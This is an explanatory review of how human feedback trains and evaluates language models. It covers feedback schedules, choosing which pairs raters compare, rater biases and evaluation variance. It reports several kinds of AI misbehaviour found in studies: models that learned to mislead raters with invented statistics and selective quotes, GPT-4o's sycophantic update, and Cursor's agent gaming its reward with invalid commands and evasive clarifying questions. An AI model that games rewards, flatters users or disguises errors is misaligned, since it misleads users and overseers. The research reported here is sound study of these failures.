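The mathematics is the same as for picking the best of many random draws. The tallest of 100,000 people is only slightly taller than the tallest of 10,000. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable improvement by 12 percent and justifies only 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The formula closely fit the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The formula assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance from a fixed range of possible answers, so its limit doesn't apply to what judgments of a newer policy's answers could add.

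### Three schedules

A developer can instead collect feedback as the policy changes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, distinguish three schedules.

Offline collection gathers all the feedback before training:

1. Generate pairs of outputs with the starting policy and collect all the comparisons.
2. Train a reward model on them.
3. Train the policy against the reward model.

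Periodic collection works in large feedback rounds:

1. Generate pairs with the latest policy and collect one round of comparisons.
2. Train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. Train a new policy against it, beginning again from the starting model.
4. Return to step 1.

Online collection makes small adjustments throughout:

1. Generate a small batch of pairs with the current policy and collect comparisons.
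2. Adjust the existing reward model.
3. Adjust the existing policy.
4. Return to step 1.

In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, each round of the periodic method used 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 comparisons in total. With 200,000 comparisons, the offline method trains the policy once, the periodic method trains it about eight times, and the online method adjusts it 3,125 times, once after each batch. Authors use these names loosely. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), for example, uses "online" for a method that collects very large batches between updates, because updating a language model takes a lot of computation.

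### What repeated rounds add

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of k rounds that each cover an equal share of the total distance d:

R = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

With the same invented values, a policy that moves a distance of 29.6 in one round scores −1.1. Covering the same distance in four rounds gives a score of 3.0, four times the single-round peak. The formula implies that the best achievable score grows in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. As the researchers say, this can hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same, but later rounds start from a better policy, which leaves less to improve.

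Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater and a small, 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round. Reward models trained on all the comparisons so far produced much better policies than those trained on only the latest round or on a sample of the same size.

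The pooled set's larger size may explain part of that advantage. Each round covered 1,000 prompts, so by the fourth round the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, while each alternative held 1,000. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000. Data quantity may also explain part of the improvement across rounds, since a pooled reward model has more data each time as well as fresher data.

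In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the policies and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The paper calls this online training, though it was periodic by the definitions above. It added 22,000 comparisons to about 96,000 earlier ones on helpfulness.

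The researchers checked whether the newer comparisons helped only by adding more data. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set covered only replies from the original model. In the other, a third of the comparisons covered that model's replies, a third covered replies that a reward model had picked, usually as the best of 16, and a third came from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

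This supports collecting judgments of better outputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly schedule, because picking the best of 16 replies also yields better outputs without retraining the policy. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, which would have favoured the newer comparisons.

Better replies were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74 percent of the time for the original model's replies, 70 percent for the picked replies and 67 percent for those from the weekly rounds. This may be one reason the gains from repeated rounds fade.

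### Updating after every 64 comparisons

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the three schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison per prompt. Instead of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgments. They converted its scores for each pair of answers into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then drew the preferred answer at random according to that probability, so it was sometimes the one with the lower score.

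In the online method, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two random ones per prompt. After adjusting the reward model, the algorithm trains the policy on the judged pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It then does the same kind of training on 64 more prompts, using only the reward model's scores. Each answer's probability rises or falls in proportion to

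P(this answer beats the other) − 1/2 + ε

If the reward model gives an answer a 73 percent chance of winning, that answer's signal is 0.23 + ε, and the other answer's is −0.23 + ε. Without ε, a small positive number that the paper calls an affirmative nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or slowing down training also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results.

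The nudge plausibly works because the two signals otherwise cancel out. Without the nudge, training pushes one answer's probability down as hard as it pushes the other's up, and making an answer less likely doesn't determine what replaces it. The nudge makes training slightly favour text the policy already writes.

A fourth method also collects feedback online, but selects which pair of answers the rater compares. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, and each one separately predicts the rater's choice. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 answers, the rater gets the one on which these predictions vary most. If half the networks give an answer a 20 percent chance of winning and half give it 80 percent, a vote will help to show which half is wrong. If they all predict 50 percent, the choice is probably a matter of taste, and a vote would provide little information.

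One prompt was a request to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With this method, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the result of 200,000 offline ones. The simulator that supplied the comparisons also judged the final answers, on 1,000 new prompts. The tenfold reduction therefore applies to learning the simulator's preferences, including its quirks, and nobody has shown the same reduction with human feedback.

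The much-quoted part of the abstract, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. It predicts that 1 million comparisons would match 1 billion offline ones, from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and the researchers fitted a and b to their results. The offline curve has to stretch 5,000 times beyond its last data point, so a small error in b matters a great deal. Suppose the fit gave a b of 0.10 and the true value were 0.12. The offline method would then need about 240 million comparisons instead of 1 billion.

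### Frequent updates or better pairs

The tenfold saving combines several changes:

| Methods compared | Main difference | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic and offline | New outputs every 25,600 comparisons | Few |
| Online and periodic | New outputs every 64 comparisons | The nudge; adjusting models instead of retraining them; training on the best and worst of 16 answers |
| Online with chosen pairs and online with random pairs | Which pair the rater sees | A slightly larger reward model |

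All three alternatives did much better than offline collection, and choosing pairs instead of using random ones brought another large improvement. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and the choice of pairs each offer enormous gains, but they quantify only the combined gain. The last row of the table is the cleanest comparison, and it tests the choice of pairs, so the evidence for choosing pairs is stronger than the evidence for updating after every batch. Some of the online method's lead over the periodic one could come from training more on each prompt.

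The headline result is also weak evidence about periodic collection, because at 20,000 comparisons the periodic method was still in its first round and had collected only judgments of the starting policy. Ten rounds of 2,000 comparisons might provide much of the online method's benefit, but this experiment didn't test that schedule.

### Choosing what raters see

Other experiments on choosing which outputs to label have had conflicting results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, using reward models and GPT-5 models as raters. Choosing which pairs to label gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

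Their method picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Asghari and colleagues instead picked pairs on which predictions conflicted. A large gap means that the model already strongly favors one answer, so the vote will often add no new information. The result is more evidence against this way of selecting pairs than against selecting pairs in general.

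Choosing the pairs did help when training was prone to collapse. On a harmlessness task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and none with chosen ones. That loss came from a few collapsed runs, and choosing the pairs prevented such collapses.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) measured how well a reward model predicted human judgments from Anthropic's public dataset. Picking the pairs on which the model was least certain gave slow progress at first but caught up later. A classical design that spreads the choices over varied examples started quickly but lost its lead later. The paper's own method, which combines the two ideas, did better than either. This test didn't include training a policy, so it can't show whether a more accurate reward model would have produced better answers.

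Ye and Benton tested two ways to choose the stories that inform the small grader's instructions. One picked the stories on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the grader disagreed most with the expert model. Neither made the grader agree with the expert more than choosing stories at random did.

There are several possible reasons why their result differs from Asghari and colleagues':

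- **Amount of feedback.** Only five to ten critiques, from a pool of about 100 stories, went into each prompt. Two prompts based on the same stories differed more than the selection methods did, so chance could easily hide a small benefit. Asghari and colleagues chose thousands of pairs and used them to change the reward model itself.
- **Measure of uncertainty.** One grader's repeated scores can vary because its sampling is random. Differences between 100 separately trained networks are a better sign that the data haven't settled a question.
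- **Form of feedback.** A critique of an ordinary story can still contain a lot of information, but a comparison of two nearly identical answers contains almost none. Avoiding wasted questions therefore matters more for light feedback.

The last explanation fits the simulation by Lightman and colleagues, where brief verdicts on steps went further when they targeted convincing wrong answers.

### Waiting for raters

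Unlike simulated raters, people take time to answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses batches of 50 because labelling delays often make it impractical to update after every judgment. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers supplied about 4,400 comparisons a week during the weekly rounds. At that pace, a batch of 64 would take about two and a half hours, 20,000 comparisons would take four and a half weeks, and 200,000 would take 45 weeks. If the tenfold saving held for people, online collection would therefore finish far sooner despite the pauses. The developer could also keep training while raters work, but the judgments would then be a few batches old.

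Detailed feedback makes frequent updates harder. At 20 minutes per critique, a batch of 64 critiques takes 21 hours of work, or more than four hours for a team of five. Longer intervals between updates may be good enough. Ye and Benton report that their fine-tuned graders' results held for any reasonable interval.

### Retraining, instability and changing instructions

Periodic collection reduces waiting but requires more computation. Suppose a developer collects ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons and retrains from scratch on all the data so far after each round. The reward model trains on 1,000 comparisons, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000, and the developer trains ten policies. Collecting all the data in a single round would require training on only 10,000 comparisons and training one policy. Online collection avoids the retraining by continuing from existing models,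 but a bad update then carries over into all later training.

Wolf and colleagues found it hard to recover a policy once it had over-optimized, as did Ye and Benton. Wolf and colleagues also found it safer to begin each round from the starting model, although this discards earlier training. New judgments are therefore most useful before quality starts to fall. If they come too late, a developer who has kept earlier versions of the policy can return to one of them.

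Fresh feedback also can't make up for a poor rater. Oh, Lee and colleagues trained policies using a small, weak reward model as the rater. When that model compared the trained policies with their starting versions, the trained policies often won more than 90 percent of the comparisons, but some lost over 10 points on standard benchmarks. Outdated feedback didn't cause these losses, because every label was for the current policy's output.

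Bai and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning made the policy's replies less varied, so raters in later rounds risked judging many similar replies. They partly countered this by letting crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, including versions from earlier rounds.

Instructions for giving feedback may need to change once their effects become visible. For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful reply. The reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Some early policies then recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers planned to ask for the best reply instead, but in early trials, having to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply confused some workers.

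Changing raters' instructions complicates the pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. If some raters choose the more harmful reply and others choose the better one, their votes mean opposite things, so developers have to record which instructions each rater followed. Raters' standards can also shift when the instructions stay the same. Bai and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers who had grown used to better models judged older ones differently. Developers could detect such a shift by including a few pairs from earlier rounds in each new round and checking whether the verdicts change.

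## Which faults models learn to fix and which they learn to hide

New judgments keep a reward model up to date with the policy's answers, but they don't help with faults that raters overlook every time. Suppose raters approve or reject each answer. The approval rate is then

share correct × approval of correct answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

If a model gets 60 percent of its answers right, and raters approve 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 64 percent. Getting 70 percent right would raise it to 68 percent. But approval would also rise to 68 percent if the model still got only 60 percent right and raters approved half of its wrong answers. Training that rewards approval favours both changes equally, and a developer who tracks only approval can't tell which has happened.

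A model can learn to hide faults without any intent to deceive. Raters reject obvious mistakes more often than wrong answers that come with a plausible explanation, so training makes the plausible errors more likely relative to the obvious ones. Quick judgments probably make this worse, because a rater can take in an answer's tone, length and layout at a glance but needs time to check a date or a calculation.

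### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with human raters and two 7-billion-parameter models. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check whether the raters' verdicts were correct.

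The 35 raters on the reading task had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Each passage takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The ten programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run each program on tests they wrote themselves.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they instead rewarded programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly the same way, and the test results matched human verdicts almost as closely as people matched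 one another.

The table shows what changed after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by raters | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
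| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases, and in the first, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

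Training removed some faults. Before it, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and the other by the end, and the programming model's code contained mistakes that raters habitually look for, such as reading past the end of a list. After training, the arguments were consistent but supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one case, the rater accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program.

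Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Hasty training data can't be the whole explanation either, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. However, the models are small by current standards, and with only ten raters, the programming result is close to the threshold of statistical significance.

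### What overall scores leave out

A rater may also notice an error and give it little weight. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text had each of ten kinds of fault. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the overall score.

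Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect. Some of that difference may come from measurement error, because workers agreed least about factual errors, and noisy labels make a fault look less important than it is.

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether confident wording hides errors. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, collected new judgments from crowdworkers, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

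The tone influenced these crowdworkers even though they had to answer a specific question about factual errors. A bad first impression had a similar effect. When workers saw an answer to a different prompt, they rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it, though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. This is only weak evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive, because the models differed in many other ways.

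### Length, layout and agreement

Length can influence raters much as confidence does. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers in that study attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

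More recent evidence suggests that layout and attitude matter even when length doesn't differ. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven public datasets of comparisons and estimated how much various features change an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
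| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public dataset) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Definite and unqualified | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |

Direct answers and structured layouts were popular across the datasets, but most other preferences depended on who was voting and what they were voting on. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, which raters in Community Alignment disliked. The PRISM raters, whom researchers had encouraged to discuss topics such as abortion and religion, preferred neutral answers. A developer who mixes several datasets may therefore train a model on contradictory preferences.

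None of these features directly measures agreement with the user's opinion, but raters who reward optimism and penalize doubt could easily teach a model to be sycophantic. The clearest recent example of sycophancy comes from a product that millions of people use.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

Users of a product give the least detailed feedback, but far more of it than paid raters do. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

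OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

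The checks before release shared some of the weaknesses of the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how they used the product. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, adding those clicks to the reward makes the model more flattering, and counting them in a trial makes the flattery look like an improvement. The update did well in the trial and in the company's automated pre-release tests, none of which was designed to track sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

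OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down from a user usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user who reads that a risky business plan is brilliant may click it months before the plan fails.

### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes a more successful use of quick feedback. As a programmer types, its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key or rejects it by carrying on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

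0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should not show it. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere.

Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. If requests arrive evenly, each cycle covers at least 25 million requests. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

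The company later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code on request, and released new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28 percent more of its edits stayed in users' code and that users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Cursor also describes two ways its agent earned reward without doing better work. The company had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The agent also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

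Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with such tricks with real users, because a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how important that condition is. Cursor found both problems by watching what the agent did, and neither required a user to mistake bad code for good.

### What users can see when they judge

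The outcomes at OpenAI and Cursor likely differed because their users differed in how well they could judge the output when giving feedback. Programmers usually know what they were about to type, so they can tell at once whether a suggestion matches it. People who ask for advice often can't tell whether it is good, though they know immediately whether they like it.

| Feedback | Faults the user can see at the time | Faults that may appear later |
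|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a code suggestion | It isn't the edit the user wanted | A bug that only unusual inputs trigger |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on advice | Rudeness, refusal, an irrelevant answer | Flattery, a false claim, a harmful plan |
| Keeping or deleting an agent's edit | The program no longer runs | A security hole that nobody has found |

Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only what users can see, and the two cases differ in other ways. Programmers accept or reject suggestions as part of writing code, so Cursor gets feedback on nearly every suggestion it shows, whereas people click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when they choose to. Cursor's figures are also self-reported and don't measure whether the accepted code was correct. Acceptance could favour code that looks right, for the same reason the votes did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

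Feedback collected later can reveal more faults. A user may approve an edit immediately and delete it an hour later when a test fails, so whether the edit stays in the code is more informative than the user's first reaction. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and receive feedback that is less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

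### What users write in reply

Users sometimes give detailed feedback unprompted, for instance by replying that argon, not carbon dioxide, is the third most common gas in the atmosphere. Researchers disagree about how useful these replies are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on them improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. When a strong model used the feedback to rewrite an answer, the result was not necessarily better than when it wrote a new one.

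Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual evaluations don't show the benefit of user feedback. They had a language model make four damaged versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote simulated user feedback about each fault. Two models then tried to improve the answers with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real user replies.

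The last column of the table shows how often another model, acting as judge, preferred the version written with feedback when only that version fixed the fault.

| Answers | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, simulated feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Damaged, simulated feedback | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
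| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The figures for damaged answers are more reliable because the researchers knew what was wrong with them. In real conversations, a fault counted as fixed if the new version did what the user's reply asked for, but only one of the two versions had been written with that reply in view. People who checked these verdicts also agreed with them only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers).

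Gemini 3 Flash also judged faults less accurately when it couldn't fix them alone. It picked the repaired answer 72.2 percent of the time for those faults, compared with 87.7 percent for faults it could fix unaided. User complaints may therefore be most useful for the faults that automatic checks judge least reliably.

Some complaints shouldn't change the model. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it isn't vegan has stated a personal requirement, and other users may want the original recipe. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, an automatic filter judged that only 47.9 percent of the negative feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

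### Reading the lessons in comparison data

A reward model can predict which answer people will choose without revealing why. To find the reasons, Movva and colleagues looked for differences between answers that predict the winner:

1. A small neural network reduces the difference between two answers to 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model looks at pairs with high values of a feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against new pairs.
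3. For each feature, a regression estimates

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

Here σ converts the sum into a probability, β measures how strongly the feature predicts votes, and γ accounts for longer answers winning more often. The features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. When raters had explained their choices in writing, 60.4 percent of the explanations matched a feature the method had found in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3 percent for a random selection of the method's other features.

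Developers can also use the method to spot lessons that won't generalize. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, mostly because the subject had little to do with the raters' questions, not because the raters were hostile to environmental concerns. A reward model trained on these votes might also penalize sustainability in answers where it matters.

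LMArena's voters disliked refusals and usually chose the unsafe answer even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the votes where this pattern was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, with no loss on other skills. This method requires someone to decide that the voters were wrong.

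The method is less suited to finding factual errors that voters missed. Movva and colleagues left out maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their text representations are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. So they can show that voters liked confident answers, but not how many of those answers were false.

### Editing the lessons

Raters can also correct a model's interpretation of their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably prefers small classes and the liberal arts, but a standard preference model could just as well infer a preference for names that come early in the alphabet.

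Their system has a language model write reasons for and against many options, then condenses these into a short list of named qualities. For films, the list includes emotional depth and humour. After each choice, the system shows the person what it has inferred, and the person can confirm or change it. It then finds a weight for each quality by minimizing

loss on the choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ_stated‖²

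The vector θ holds the weights, and θ_stated holds the weights implied by the person's edits. The second term keeps the weights small, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. The edits matter most when there are only a few choices, and less as more come in.

About 900 people took part, half choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and half between films, with 20 choices each. Limiting the model to ten named qualities made its predictions 8.1 points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 for films than using ten random features. The edits had less consistent effects:

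| How people edited | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People who confirmed or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the resulting summary, although their edits hadn't made its predictions more accurate. Approval therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when people are judging a description of themselves. The researchers applied the method to language model answers only offline, without human editors. It identified qualities such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but these covered just 6 percent of the variation between answers. An editor could tell such a system to stop rewarding length, but could hardly correct an error that neither the editor nor the system had detected.

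### What more detail can and can't cure

Detailed feedback catches some faults that comparisons miss. If two answers both wrongly name carbon dioxide as the third most common gas in the atmosphere, a vote between them can't penalize the error, but a rater who marks errors can mark it in both. Similarly, a rater who notices a false date in an otherwise excellent answer may still vote for that answer, but will mark the date if asked to mark errors.

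Faults in categories that raters don't mark can still get worse. When Wu and colleagues removed one of their three reward models, the fault it had covered got worse. In the problem about Julia's boat, a label on only the final answer likewise rewards a correct answer reached through wrong steps. If raters mark only facts and relevance, the reward doesn't penalize the policy for sounding too certain, and that certainty can make later factual errors harder for raters to catch.

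Detailed feedback can also be biased, since assertive wording affects how raters label errors. Asking raters for reasons wouldn't necessarily expose this bias, since few would write that they believed a claim because it sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several raters' judgments, though combining them helps less when the same wording misleads every rater.

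Wen and colleagues collected only verdicts on whole outputs and leave open whether more detailed feedback would be less prone to the problem. Their programming results give some reason to doubt it, because wrong programs got past even raters who ran their own tests, which is closer checking than most people do when they vote. To test this directly, researchers could train one policy on verdicts and another on marked errors, then have experts with no time limit count the faults in both policies' outputs, including kinds the original raters never marked.

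The time and tools raters have may matter more than the form of their feedback. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, letting raters search for facts made their judgments much more useful, although they still recorded only which answer was better. But raters can look something up only if they suspect it is wrong, and a list of error categories can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. Before the GPT-4o update, the only warning OpenAI describes came from expert testers who had no category for what bothered them.

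## Many quick votes or few careful reviews in evaluation

A rater's mistake in an evaluation doesn't change the model, but it can affect which version developers release. Some evaluations rank models, and a few thousand votes can show that people prefer one to another. Others look for specific faults, such as wrong drug dosages, which take closer review to find.

### Items and raters

An evaluation score is an average over a sample, so other prompts or other raters would have produced a slightly different one. If N items each get K independent ratings, the variance of the mean score is

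item variance / N + rater variance / (N × K)

Item variance measures how much true quality differs between items, and rater variance measures how much ratings of the same item differ. Miller (2024) derives this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for a model that answers each question K times. The same algebra applies when K people each rate an answer once.

Suppose a developer can collect 600 judgments, the item variance is 1 and the rater variance is 2. With one rating on each of 600 items, the variance of the mean score is 1/600 + 2/600, or 0.005. With three ratings on each of 200 items, it is 1/200 + 2/600, or 0.0083. The rater term stays the same because both plans collect 600 ratings, but the item term triples. At three ratings per item, the developer would need 1,000 judgments to bring the variance back down to 0.005.

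Extra ratings help when items are scarce. A developer with only 200 items can cut the variance from 0.015 to 0.0083 by collecting three ratings on each instead of one. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.005, though, because the 200 items are only a sample of what users might ask.

### When extra raters pay

The 600-judgment example treats new items as free. If each item has a cost of its own, the best number of ratings per item is

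K* = √(rater variance × cost per item / (item variance × cost per rating))

Suppose an expert needs eight hours to prepare a realistic task, and each review of a model's work on it takes one hour. With the same variances as before, K* is √(2 × 8 / 1), or 4. In that case, 900 hours is enough for 75 tasks with four reviews each, which gives a variance of 0.02. Using 100 tasks with one review each takes the same time but gives a variance of 0.03.

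If the developer reuses the tasks to test ten models, each model's share of the preparation is 0.8 hours and K* falls to about 1.3. A benchmark used to test many models therefore needs fewer reviews per answer than one built for a single test.

School essays also take a lot of work to collect, because a student has to write each one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates that scores from one human rater need at least four prompts per task type to reach the target reliability, while scores from two raters need only two. Both options use four ratings per task type, but with two raters each student writes half as many essays.

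The formula applies only to a mean score. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers' ratings of images, at $0.004 each, to test explanations of what individual neurons in a model respond to. The images had no separate cost, so one rater per image would be best under the formula. But the goal was to minimize an error rate, and two raters per image did best for most budgets. One was enough when a model supplied an initial estimate.

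### The dispute over ratings per item

Several studies have asked how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters, and their advice seems to conflict.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, favour rating more items. Professional translators used the detailed MQM scheme to mark errors from 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese translation systems, and three translators rated each document. The researchers drew many smaller simulated studies from these ratings and compared them in pairs. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs in which every significant difference between systems in the first study points the same way in the second.

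At equal cost, one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2. This may be because much of the disagreement between translators averaged out over many documents. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 across all the documents they shared.

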